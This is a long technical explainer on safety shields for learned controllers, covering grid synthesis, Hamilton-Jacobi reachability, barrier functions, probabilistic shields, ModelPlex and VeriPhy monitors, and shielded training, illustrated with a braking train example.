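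The hard part is working out where an action can lead from a given cell. The cell contains infinitely many states, and no algorithm can answer this question exactly for hybrid systems in general. The reachability tool JuliaReach calculates a region certain to contain every successor. The region may be larger than necessary, which makes the shield stricter, but the proof still holds. Brorholt and colleagues developed a method that simulates a few evenly spaced states from each cell for one cycle and records the cells where they end up.

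On a grid of 3.6 million cells, their method took 19 minutes with four sample points per dimension. JuliaReach took 41 hours. With a coarser time step, it took 24.5 hours but classed the starting state as unsafe.

Transitions estimated by simulation do not give a proof, because the simulations can miss a cell that the ball might reach, and the theorem that carries safety over from the grid to the real system assumes that none is missed. Brorholt and colleagues say that their method cannot give hard guarantees, and they tested the shields statistically instead. On a coarser grid, they found an unsafe run with two sample points per dimension, but none in a million runs with four.

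With 99% confidence, a million clean runs limit the failure probability to about five in a million per run. At that rate, a railway with 10,000 station stops a day could still see an overrun every 20 days. A proved shield is safe under any controller, but this result applies only to the agent in the test, which chose its actions at random to challenge the shield. A learned controller might spend its time in quite different states.

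A sampling-based algorithm can produce a shield only because its samples missed some transitions, as a voltage converter, one of Brorholt and colleagues' industrial examples, shows. The algorithm produced a shield that passed the test when it used two sample points per dimension, but it classified the starting state as unsafe when it used three or four points with the same cells. The two-point shield may still be safe in practice, since the grid exaggerates what the opponent can do, but the method does not establish this. Brorholt and colleagues leave the formal verification of finished shields to future work.

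The group has since reduced the number of cells. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) observe that grids fail when a system moves diagonally across the cells, so they change the coordinates to prevent this. A flying ball's height and speed change all the time, but its mechanical energy stays constant between bounces and hits. Using energy and speed as coordinates reduced the number of cells from 520,000 to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. With energy and height instead, the algorithm marked every cell unsafe, because those coordinates don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling. For a pole balanced on a cart, the researchers knew of no useful quantity that stays constant, so they fitted a curve to the result of a rough three-step calculation. This reduced the number of cells only from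 900 to 400.

The train has a coordinate of this kind, the margin e − x − v²/2B, which stays constant under full braking. On a grid of margin and speed, a braking train never moves into a cell with less margin, so even very coarse cells give the correct set of safe states, although the guard for acceleration is still imprecise. But an engineer who knows this coordinate already knows the invariant, which is that the margin is never negative.

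Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, present a tool that automates the whole procedure for models written for the model checker Uppaal. It also merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions, which cut the ball's shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 rectangles, small enough for an embedded computer. The tool still relies on simulation, and it samples random events instead of covering their range systematically as the 2023 method does. The researchers acknowledge that it can therefore miss rare outcomes. They tested each shield on 10,000 runs and saw no failures, which limits the failure probability to about 0.05% per run, a bound a hundred times weaker than the one from a million runs.

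### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A grid game labels each cell safe or unsafe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a number, the *value*, which measures how close the system will come to disaster if the controller does its best and the disturbances do their worst. For the train, the quantity to watch is the distance left, l = e − x. The value V of a state is the smallest l that will ever occur from there on:

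V(state) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest l at any future time

The envelope is the set of states where V is at least zero. Without disturbances, the train's best control is full braking, and e − x is smallest when the train stops, so V = e − x − v²/2B. With 300 m left at 20 m/s, V is 50. With 240 m left at the same speed, V is −10 because the train will overrun e by 10 m.

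For most systems nobody knows the best control beforehand. The method finds V from an equation instead. In any state there are two possibilities. Either l is already at its lowest, so that V = l, or the worst moment is still to come, in which case V stays constant as long as both sides play perfectly. In a single line, with V̇ for the rate at which V changes as the system moves:

min { l − V, max over controls, min over disturbances, of V̇ } = 0

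For the train, V̇ = −v(1 + a/B), which reaches its maximum of zero under full braking (a = −B). Because l − V = v²/2B is also never negative, the formula for V satisfies the equation. In general, a computer starts with V = l and steps backward in time until the values stop changing. This procedure is the continuous counterpart of the search that marked the drone's dangerous cells.

The inner minimum is taken over disturbances. If wind and slopes can add at most 0.1 m/s² to the train's acceleration, the worst case is a constant forward push of that size. As on the 1% slope, the train then needs about 286 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the value at 300 m falls from 50 to 14. The disturbance may change at any instant, so the result also covers a gust that strengthens halfway through a control cycle, a case left out of Fulton and Platzer's car model.

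Few systems have a formula for V, so the computer normally stores its value at the points of a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the train needs 10,000 numbers. Six dimensions need 10¹², or four terabytes at four bytes each, and the program has to update all of them repeatedly. A full model of a drone, with its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, has twelve dimensions and would need 10²⁴. Engineers can sometimes split a system into smaller parts and solve each separately, but this usually makes the envelope stricter. The proof applies to the exact solution, while the values on a grid contain numerical errors. Near the edge of the envelope, a small error can turn a negative value into a positive one, so a rigorous result also needs a bound on the error.

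A neural network can replace the grid. Training adjusts the network until its output nearly satisfies the equation at millions of sampled states. The network's size need not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this method can handle systems far too large for a grid, but it doesn't prove that the result is correct. Even when the average error in the equation is small, the error in V at a particular state can be large. For example, the network may output +5 m where the true value is −10 m. If a verification program proves that the network is never wrong by more than 15 m, the shield can restore the guarantee by requiring a value of at least 15 m instead of zero. Such proofs take much more computation as the network and the number of variables grow. Simulating the system from many sampled states takes less computation but gives only a statistical bound, like the one for the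 bouncing ball.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h is positive inside the candidate envelope and zero on its edge. The controller may use only commands that keep h from falling too fast:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it, and at h = 0 it may not move outward at all. If the condition holds at every moment, h shrinks no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so a system that starts inside stays inside.

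For the train, h = e − x − v²/2B is a suitable function. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/B), so for a moving train the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s with 350 m left, h is 100 m. With α = 0.1 per second, the acceleration limit is 0.8 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.4 m/s², so the train has to brake with at least half force. With α = 0.5 per second, the limit is 0.8 × (2.5 − 1) = 1.2 m/s², which is more than the engine can deliver, so the condition doesn't restrict the controller.

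The constant α thus determines how early the shield intervenes, and a smaller α gives a smoother ride but a less permissive shield. At 20 m/s, a shield with α = 0.1 forbids full power below 575 m and coasting below 450 m. With α = 0.5, these distances are 315 m and 290 m. The guards derived from the one-second control cycle allow full power down to 282.9 m and coasting down to 270 m.

A shield built this way can correct a command instead of rejecting it. If the learned controller outputs 0.2 m/s² where the limit is −0.4, the shield sends −0.4, the nearest value that satisfies the condition. In many mechanical systems, ḣ depends linearly on the commands, so finding the nearest allowed command is a small optimization problem (a quadratic program) that a computer can solve in every cycle. This requires no grid, so the runtime check stays fast for systems with dozens of variables.

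The hard part is finding an h for which the actuators can meet the condition in every state where h is at least zero. The train's function works because full braking makes ḣ zero. The simpler function h = e − x fails. Its rate of change is −v, so with α = 0.5 the condition only limits the speed to half the distance left. A train at 20 m/s with 40 m to go meets that limit but needs 250 m to stop.

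No general method produces a valid h. Engineers can derive one from a fallback controller they understand, as with the train. For systems with polynomial equations and few variables, optimization programs can search for a polynomial h. Engineers can also train a neural network to represent h, but it then needs the same separate check as a learned value function. If a Hamilton-Jacobi value function is feasible to compute, it can serve as h wherever it is smooth. For the train, h and the value function are identical.

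The proof also assumes that the condition holds at every instant, so relying on it for a controller that decides once a second repeats the mistake of leaving out the control cycle. With α = 2, a train travelling at 20 m/s with 270 m left has a margin h of 20 m. The condition limits its acceleration to 0.8 m/s², so full power is allowed. One second at full power reduces the margin by 32.9 m, and the train will then overrun by 12.9 m even under maximum braking.

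Choosing a small α does not remove the problem. If the train is standing still with 30 cm left, ḣ is zero for any acceleration, so the condition permits full power whatever α is. After a second the train has rolled 25 cm and needs another 16 cm to stop, so it ends up 11 cm too far. The sound remedy is to require that h stay at or above a chosen fraction of its present value until the next decision. If that fraction is zero, this is the guard from the dL model. Hamilton-Jacobi shields have the same problem when they let the learned controller act freely until V reaches zero, because up to a second may then pass before the brakes come on.

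### When no action is free of risk

In the drone's game, 2A is dangerous because the wind can push the drone northeast three times in a row. If each gust has an independent probability of 5% and the drone keeps flying north, this happens once in 8,000 flights (0.05³). Few operators would exclude a cell from the envelope for a risk that small. In other systems, guarding against the worst case leaves no envelope, for instance when a drone shares its airspace with aircraft that might do anything.

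In such cases designers can use a probabilistic shield, which finds the smallest achievable risk by calculating backward from the last step, as in the game. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. With more steps left, the risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and the risk of a state is that of its least risky action. From 4A, the drone has to fly north past three cells where a gust would throw it against the wall, so its risk is 14.3% (1 − 0.95³). Computing time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps. Designers normally use a finite number of steps because a risk that recurs forever will eventually lead to an unsafe state.

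The designer must then decide how much risk to permit. Jansen and colleagues proposed a relative rule, the *δ-shield*, which allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available in that state. If δ = 0.5 and the safest action has a 1% risk, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has at least one action available.

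Both absolute and relative rules ignore accumulated risk when they judge each step separately. In a four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, a shield without memory allows the risky action every time because harmless actions could follow, so the total risk can reach 34.4% against a limit of 10%. Könighofer and colleagues object to fixing this by remembering the first risky action and forbidding a second, because that punishes the agent for a risk that has already passed without harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a shield without memory, for tractability, and acknowledges that it ignores accumulated risk. If no action is safe enough, that shield allows only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

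In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) require a shield to keep every agent's total risk within a given limit and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. The classical shield meets both requirements when the limit is zero. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state model and prove that no shield can meet both requirements in it, even with memory.

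The proof uses an example equivalent to a coin toss. Heads and tails lead to different states, each with one harmless action and one disastrous action, and the probability of disaster may not exceed 50%. An agent that chooses disaster after only one of the two outcomes is within the limit, but an agent that chooses it after both always ends in disaster. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent proposes the disastrous action. If the shield blocks it, it may be interfering with an agent that is within the limit. If the shield allows it, it must block the disastrous action after tails, and so it interferes with an agent that chooses disaster only after tails. The shield cannot tell an acceptable agent from one that chooses disaster after both outcomes, because the limit applies to all possible runs together and the shield observes only one.

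Heck and colleagues therefore relax one of the two demands. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every branch that did not occur. It adds up the extra risk along the actual run, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it. If an action would push the total over the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the four-step example, the first risky action uses up the full 0.1. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. This is correct because the example has only one surviving branch. In the coin toss, however, the shield permits disaster after both heads and tails, so the overall risk exceeds the limit.

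The *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other branches and about the future, and permits a risk only when the agent has been cautious enough earlier to stay within the limit. In the four-step example, it forces the harmless action for the first three steps and allows the risky one at the last. It never exceeds the limit, but in the experiments it was about as strict as the classical shield.

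Heck and colleagues call a shield *saturated* if it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further agent. Saturated shields lie between these two. In the coin toss, one such shield permits disaster only after heads and another only after tails. Saturated shields always exist, but no known algorithm constructs one directly, so Heck and colleagues approach them incrementally. They start from the classical shield and go through a log of situations and proposed actions, allowing each action only if the worst total risk that any agent could then reach stays within the limit. The order matters because allowing a useless action early can leave too little of the risk limit for a better one later.

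The shield can also become more permissive during operation, as long as it changes only between runs. It blocks a new action the first time and may allow it from the next run on. Changing the shield during a run would break the guarantee. After a coin flip, for example, it would add the permission for whichever side came up, so an agent that always chooses disaster would cause it in every run.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four small planning problems. In one of them, a drone delivery model with 1,859 states and a risk limit of 20%, an agent trained without regard to safety had a crash probability of 24.0%. The shields changed that probability as follows.

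| Shield | Crash probability | Share of the agent's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, no avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield that limits the difference in risk | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The δ-shield allowed every action and exceeded the limit. The two new shields with memory stayed within it and allowed about three times as many actions as the classical shield. This advantage nearly disappeared when the limit was strict. At a limit of 1%, the shield built from a log allowed 21.8% of actions. The advantage also disappeared for an agent that moved at random in the same model, probably because it rarely repeats a history for which the shield has already permitted an action. The version without memory did better for that agent.

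The new shields had moderate overhead, handling at least 700 queries per second and adding less than 500 megabytes of memory. Most of those built from a log came close to their final permissiveness within 40,000 entries. However, the tests used small grid worlds and a battery-management problem, and the guarantee requires the designers to know every transition probability exactly.

### The methods compared

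The table lists what each method guarantees when its model is right, and what stands in the way of larger systems.

| Method | Guarantee | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety game on a finite model | Proof against every move of the environment; largest possible envelope | The number of states multiplies with every component |
| Grid with over-approximated transitions | Proof for the continuous system, often with a stricter envelope | 41 hours for a ball with two variables |
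| Grid with simulated transitions | Statistical evidence only | The number of cells; rare events that the samples miss |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid | Proof against the worst disturbance, if numerical errors have a bound | 10¹² grid points in six dimensions |
| Neural value function | None without a separate check | The cost of that check |
| Control barrier function | Proof in continuous time; sampled control needs a stronger condition | Finding a valid function h |
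| Probabilistic shield without memory, judging each step afresh | A limit on the risk of each step if the agent acts safely afterward; none on the total | The number of states |
| Shields that Heck and colleagues build from logs | A limit on the total risk of any agent | Exact probabilities; large logs of past behaviour |

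## Turning the envelope into a runtime check with a fallback

The train's computer must apply the envelope within each cycle, using only the sensor readings and one proposed command. With a finite model, it looks up the state in a table, and with a barrier function, it evaluates an inequality. A dL model takes more work because its controller is a program that contains many choices and tests, and the running code must allow only what that program allows.

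### From the verified controller to an arithmetic test

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks each decision before it reaches the actuators, because once the invariant fails, full braking can no longer stop the train in time.

Their method starts with a yes-or-no question: does the verified controller have a run that leads from the present state to the same state with the proposed command? In dL, with a plus sign marking the values after the decision, the question is whether this formula is true:

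⟨Ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺)

To evaluate the formula directly, the computer would have to search through all the choices in the program. KeYmaera X avoids this by simplifying the formula one axiom at a time before the train runs. A choice between branches becomes an "or", a test becomes an "and", and an assignment becomes a substitution. The statement a := *, which picks any real number, becomes a claim that a suitable number exists, and the monitor checks this claim using the proposed command as the number. Once only arithmetic is left, KeYmaera X drops whatever it can prove true in all states, and the rest is the controller monitor. Every step replaces a formula with one that is equivalent or stricter, so the monitor may reject an action that the model permits but never accepts one that the model forbids.

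The example train's controller may choose any acceleration u between −B and A, with separate guards for trains that keep moving and trains that stop within the cycle. Its monitor is:

```
−B ≤ u ≤ A  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  x⁺ = x  ∧  v⁺ = v  ∧
(   (v + uT ≥ 0  ∧  x + vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/2B ≤ e)
  ∨ (v + uT < 0  ∧  x + v²/(2|u|) ≤ e) )
```

The first line requires the command to be within the actuator limits and the decision to change only the acceleration. The second line applies if the train is still moving at the end of the cycle, and the third applies if it stops before then.

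The second line is easier to read in terms of the margin, e − x − v²/2B. A little algebra turns it into

(1 + u/B)(vT + uT²/2) ≤ e − x − v²/2B

The left side is the margin the action uses up. At 20 m/s, one second of full power uses 32.9 m, coasting uses 20 m, braking at half force uses 9.9 m and full braking uses nothing. Full braking therefore passes the test in every state where the invariant holds, which makes it a valid fallback.

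Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the invariant holds and a decision passes the monitor, the invariant still holds after the decision and the plant can evolve from the resulting state. The proof about the model then applies to the rest of the cycle.

Such a formula is quick to evaluate at runtime, since evaluating it for given numbers takes time proportional to its length. Deciding whether it holds for all numbers can take doubly exponential time, but KeYmaera X does that beforehand. Mitsch and Platzer also prove that an algorithm can always derive the monitor if the model has no nested loops and its differential equations are solvable. They tried the method on five earlier case studies, including the European train control system and a robot that avoids obstacles. Their first implementation produced long monitors, which they shortened with unverified software and then had to verify again,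 but the newer one does everything inside the prover.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares these monitors with those of the older Simplex architecture. Engineers use both in the same way, but ModelPlex generates its monitors from the verified model, along with a proof that they are correct. ModelPlex also generates the model monitors.

### Rounding errors and interval arithmetic

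The monitor is a formula about exact real numbers, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent a position around 100 km only in steps of about 8 mm. Near the edge of the envelope, a rounding error can change the monitor's answer from "no" to "yes", and the proof then no longer applies to the running program.

*Interval arithmetic* solves this by storing a lower and an upper bound for every quantity, and always rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so the exact value always lies between them. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. Suppose full power requires between 282.90 and 282.92 m of track, and between 282.91 and 282.93 m is left. The two intervals overlap, so the result is "unknown". The shield treats "unknown" as a rejection and brakes. This sacrifices a centimetre or two of usable track, but the proof still holds.

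### VeriPhy's chain of proofs

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built *VeriPhy*, a tool that carries a safety proof from a dL model down to machine code. It first combines the monitors and the fallback into a program they call a sandbox, which runs the shield's control loop around the untrusted controller. It then carries the proof down to machine code in five steps.

| Link | What the proof establishes | Where the proof is done |
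|---|---|---|
| dL model | The modelled system never becomes unsafe | KeYmaera X |
| Sandbox in dL | The sandbox is safe whatever the untrusted controller proposes | KeYmaera X |
| Sandbox with interval arithmetic | Every result the intervals confirm is also true of the exact numbers | Isabelle/HOL |
| Program in the language CakeML | The program does what the sandbox prescribes | HOL4 |
| Machine code for ARM or x64 processors | The code does what the CakeML program prescribes | The verified CakeML compiler |

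Bohrer and colleagues needed the general-purpose theorem provers Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 because KeYmaera X can prove properties of trains and robots but not of processors. They also used Isabelle/HOL to verify a separate checker for KeYmaera X's proofs, so an error in the core of KeYmaera X would invalidate a safety proof only if Isabelle's core also failed. The checker took 6.5 seconds to recheck the robot example.

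VeriPhy stores its bounds as 32-bit integers, so engineers have to choose their units with care. If they gave the train's speed in millimetres per second, its square would overflow at speeds above 46 m/s (167 km/h). The tool detects such overflows and replaces the result with infinity. The train would still be safe, but the shield would brake the train whenever it exceeded 46 m/s.

The proofs do not cover KeYmaera X's arithmetic solvers, a hand-written parser, or the manual translation of definitions between the two general-purpose provers, so users must trust all three. Users must also supply the driver code that reads the sensors and moves the actuators, and the proof assumes that this code works. The machine code may run out of memory and exit, so the hardware around it should brake when commands stop coming.

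### The robot experiments

Bohrer and colleagues tested VeriPhy on a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 cm/s. The robot may keep driving only if the distance left is at least its top speed times the longest control cycle. The longest cycle is 220 milliseconds, so the robot needs at least 5.5 cm. Otherwise, the fallback sets the speed to zero.

The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight at it under one of two untrusted controllers. The first was correct, and the monitor never had to intervene. The second was deliberately faulty and jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved toward it, and followed when the obstacle moved away. Bohrer and colleagues report that the shield was not overly conservative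 and did not raise excessive false alarms.

The experiment shows that verified code can run fast enough on cheap hardware. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the proof assumes exact readings and the distance sensor could be off by 3 cm in either direction, more than half of the 5.5 cm threshold. The researchers covered the error with a safety margin of about 3 cm, which they chose by measuring the robot. The model also lets the robot change speed instantly, which is reasonable for a slow robot but would be badly wrong for a train. VeriPhy generated a sandbox for a train controller, but the hardware tests involved only the robot. Later work listed on the web page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* extends the approach to robots that drive between waypoints and to a wider range of models.

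### What to do after a rejection

Switching to the fallback is the simplest response. In VeriPhy, any controller can serve as the fallback if its decisions pass the monitor in every state where the invariant holds. But a verified fallback is usually crude. Full braking, for example, is uncomfortable for passengers and far more than safety requires when a command is only slightly excessive.

The shield can instead substitute the nearest safe action, as a barrier-function shield does. This is called *action projection*. Suppose the learned controller proposes full power at 20 m/s with 260 m left. The margin is 10 m, and the highest acceleration that stays within it is −0.396 m/s², about half of full braking. The shield sends this value, so passengers feel a much gentler intervention than full braking.

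But that single cycle uses up the whole margin. One second later the train is travelling at 19.6 m/s with 240.2 m left and needs exactly 240.2 m to stop, so it must brake fully from then on. The fallback would have kept all 10 m of margin. If a learned controller keeps commanding too much acceleration, a projecting shield will therefore stay at the edge of the envelope, where even a small model error can cause an overrun. Engineers can reduce this risk by projecting into a smaller envelope that keeps a few metres in reserve.

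Projection also gets harder when there is a gap in the set of safe actions. A drone flying toward a pillar may pass on the left or on the right. If the learned controller's proposals alternate between slightly left and slightly right of straight ahead, the nearest safe command can switch sides every cycle. The shield can run any substitute command through the monitor, just as it does the controller's proposals, so the optimization code doesn't need its own proof.

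A third option is to choose from several verified controllers. A train's shield could try gentle braking at 0.4 m/s² first and use full braking only if gentle braking fails the test. At 20 m/s with 260 m left, gentle braking passes because the test requires 259.9 m.

Some systems need a family of controllers because no single simple one is safe in all conditions. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone in wind, which may need a different controller for each wind direction. They generate many linear controllers by randomly varying the model and the cost function that each controller minimizes. A linear controller computes each command as a weighted sum of the state variables. A search then chooses which controller runs during each time interval. It discards a choice if another keeps the system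 within a smaller set of states, since the smaller set is at least as safe.

At runtime, their shield calculates every state the neural network's proposed action could lead to in one step, given bounded noise. It intervenes only if some of these states lie outside both the region verified for the family and the set of permitted starting states. Xiong and Jagannathan report verifying systems with over 800 dimensions, far too many for a grid. But the method requires a linear model, or a linear approximation with its error counted as noise. Its guarantee is also probabilistic and covers a fixed number of steps, which makes it weaker than a proved invariant for a train that must never overrun.

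### Returning control to the learned controller

In the classical Simplex design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. VeriPhy gets a new proposal from the untrusted controller in every cycle and uses it if it passes the monitor's check. This is safe because the monitor checks every new proposal and the fallback preserves the invariant. The only drawback of switching back this way is its effect on how the train drives.

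Suppose a badly trained network always proposes full power. From 20 m/s with 260 m left, the shield brakes for 18 seconds, until the train slows to 5.6 m/s. One second of full power then uses only 9.5 m of margin, so the proposal passes. The train speeds up to 6.1 m/s, the monitor rejects the next proposal and the brakes come on again. The train has stayed safe, but no railway would accept a ride that switches between braking and full power like this.

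Before returning control, the fallback can simulate the next ten or twenty seconds with the learned controller in charge, and hand over only if the monitor would accept every proposal. The network that always proposes full power would fail this test, while one that had made a single bad proposal would soon regain control. This rule is better than waiting for a comfortable margin, say 50 m, which would not work for the train because full braking keeps the margin constant in the model. The train would brake to a standstill with its 10 m margin, and the learned controller would not regain control until the scheduler moved the stopping point.

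The *Neural Simplex Architecture* of Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020) includes a rule for returning control to the network and retrains the network while the trusted controller is in charge. They argue that earlier work on Simplex paid little attention to switching back and had no way to correct the controller whose mistake caused the switch. They tested their design on systems including a rover crossing a field of obstacles and an artificial pancreas. The retraining is meant to make interventions rarer, but safety does not depend on its success as long as the check stays in place.

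### Timing

The monitor uses T as the longest time that can pass before the next decision takes effect. Reading the sensors, running the neural network, evaluating the monitor and sending the command all take time, and the previous command stays in force until they finish.

Suppose these steps take 0.3 seconds and the engineer has ignored this delay. The train is under full power at 20 m/s with 283 m left when the sensors take their reading. The network proposes full power again, and the monitor accepts the command because it calculates that only 282.9 m is needed. The next command takes effect 1.3 seconds after the reading. By then the train has used 42.9 m of margin, but it had only 33 m, so it overruns by about 10 m even if it then brakes fully.

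The shield can avoid this by first calculating where the train will be when the new command takes effect, which it can do because it knows the old command. In the example, the train will have 23.2 m of margin by then, and the monitor rejects full power. Raising T to 1.3 seconds is not quite enough, since the first 0.3 seconds may pass under a stronger command than the one the monitor is checking.

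The time limit must hold in the worst case. On the VeriPhy robot, a cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, mostly because the distance sensor communicated through a slow Python driver. Bohrer and colleagues used 220 milliseconds in the model. Their program also clears unused memory after every cycle, because an unpredictable clean-up could delay a decision. The plant monitor raises an alarm if a cycle takes too long, but only after the delay has occurred.

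The learned controller can cause such a delay itself. VeriPhy's loop calls the untrusted controller and waits for it to return, so a network that hung would block the check. Engineers can prevent this by running the network separately from the check and giving it a deadline. If no proposal arrives in time, the shield uses the fallback. A hardware timer can apply the brakes if the shield stops responding.

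### Keeping the shield out of the learner's reach

The safety theorem holds for any command the learned controller proposes, but it assumes the controller can affect the train only by proposing commands. If the controller and the shield share memory, a bug in the neural network's software could overwrite the shield's data. Changing the stored braking rate from 0.8 to 8 m/s², for example, would reduce the calculated stopping distance at 20 m/s from 250 m to 25 m. A fault could also replace a command after the monitor has approved it. In either case, the train could overrun even though the monitor's code is correct.

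Bohrer and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the untrusted controller cannot access the sandbox's memory. They refer to verified memory isolation as an established but active field of research. An operating system whose own proof covers the separation of programs could provide this isolation, as could a second processor for the shield with its own connection to the sensors. Either way, the only path to the brakes and the engine must run through the shield.

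### Proving the network safe before deployment

Engineers could drop the runtime check on decisions if they could prove that the trained network never proposes an unsafe action. For the train, the envelope reduces this to proving that the network's output passes the controller monitor at every position and speed that satisfy the invariant. If so, the usual induction shows that the network keeps the train safe forever, without a fallback or sudden braking.

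*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. The method derives a specification for the network from a proved dL envelope, then uses neural network verification software to prove that the network meets it. The most efficient of these tools handle only linear conditions, but envelopes contain terms such as v²/2B. A second algorithm, Mosaic, therefore splits the problem into linear ones and uses exact reasoning wherever the linear approximation finds a possible violation.

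They applied the method to a standard benchmark for vertical collision avoidance, in which neural networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or do neither. The benchmark is modelled on ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing to help large aircraft avoid collisions. ACAS X chooses its advice from large tables, which neural networks can compress.

Verification of ACAS X had begun with those tables. *Formal Verification of ACAS X* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) works out the positions and speeds of two aircraft for which each piece of advice is safe, and proves the result in dL. It then compares this result with the system's actual advice and finds conflicts. A conflict need not end in a collision, since the system can still correct its first advice with a second, which the analysis also covers. But each conflict identifies a situation that the developers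 should examine and that ordinary simulation might never have produced.

Teuber and colleagues proved that the neural networks were safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others the networks were unsafe, and the method listed every region of states that contained a counterexample. An exhaustive list is more useful than a single counterexample because engineers can use it to decide where to retrain the network or keep a shield.

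A proof of this kind still depends on the model of the aircraft's motion. It also applies only to the network that was verified, so any further training requires a new proof, whereas a shield needs no new proof. If the network has a flaw, the proof attempt fails and engineers cannot use the network as it is. With a shield, they can still use it because the shield blocks the bad proposals.

### Shielding only the unverified regions

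*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches by verifying as much of the network's input space as possible and running the shield only in the rest.

Testing alone was not enough in their first experiment. They trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles in Particle World, a simple two-dimensional environment, and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but formal verification found inputs for which each of them would act unsafely. In a later comparison, the agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with one.

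However, an episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time with the shield as without it. The shield changed fewer than 9% of the actions on average, but it had to check all of them.

To reduce this overhead, Corsi and colleagues first divide the input space into regions and use random samples to estimate which are safe. They then check the regions that seem safe with the verification tool Marabou and reclassify any region with a counterexample as unsafe. This left about 60,000 small unsafe regions on average, so many that looking up the current state among them would have offset much of the reduction. The researchers therefore merged neighbouring regions, which puts some safe states under the shield's supervision but never removes an unsafe one. The preparation took roughly two hours per network on a computing cluster, almost all of it spent on formal verification.

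They ran the same comparison on a robot that finds its way through an unknown arena with only its own sensors.

| | Particle World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time with the shield always on, relative to no shield | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Share of steps with the guided shield on | 29 to 45% | 1 to 62% |
| Computing time with the guided shield, relative to no shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
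| Time saved compared with the shield always on | 41 to 65% | 21 to 71% |

For the robot, Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification to save time and relied on the sampled estimates, so its unshielded regions are only probably safe. In Particle World the safety guarantee is formal, but even the guided shield multiplied the computation per episode by at least 13.

The method's value depends mainly on how long the shield's check takes. Corsi and colleagues used a shield with 1,000 logical formulas, which a solver had to process at every step. The train's monitor needs only a handful of multiplications, so checking whether the current state lies in a verified region could take longer than running the monitor. Switching the shield off in a verified region also removes some protection. The network's command then goes straight to the actuators, so a memory fault that altered the network after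 verification would go unnoticed.

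## Training the learned controller under a shield

A shield can also run while the controller is still learning, which is when the controller makes most of its mistakes. The safety proof still applies because it holds for any commands the controller proposes. During shielded training, however, the learner never experiences the train overrunning, and the shield overrides some of its commands. How engineers connect the shield to the learner therefore affects how fast it learns and whether the finished controller can drive safely without the shield.

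### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

In *pre-shielding*, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions each cycle, and the learner picks one. In *post-shielding*, the learner picks any action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe, as the train's shield has done so far. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both and call them preemptive and post-posed shielding.

Pre-shielding requires an algorithm that accepts such a list, usually as a *mask* that marks each action as allowed or forbidden. Suppose the train's controller has only three commands, full braking, coasting and full power, and its network gives them probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. At 20 m/s with 275 m left, coasting is safe but full power is not. The mask sets the probability of full power to zero and scales braking up to 25% and coasting to 75%. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts such probabilities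 in small steps, has a masked version. Deep Q-learning (DQN) has one too. In DQN, a network estimates the return from each action, and the learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. A masked DQN learner must also leave out forbidden actions when it estimates the value of the next state. Otherwise the estimate could be based on full power in a state where the shield never allows it, and the learner would never get the experience needed to correct the error.

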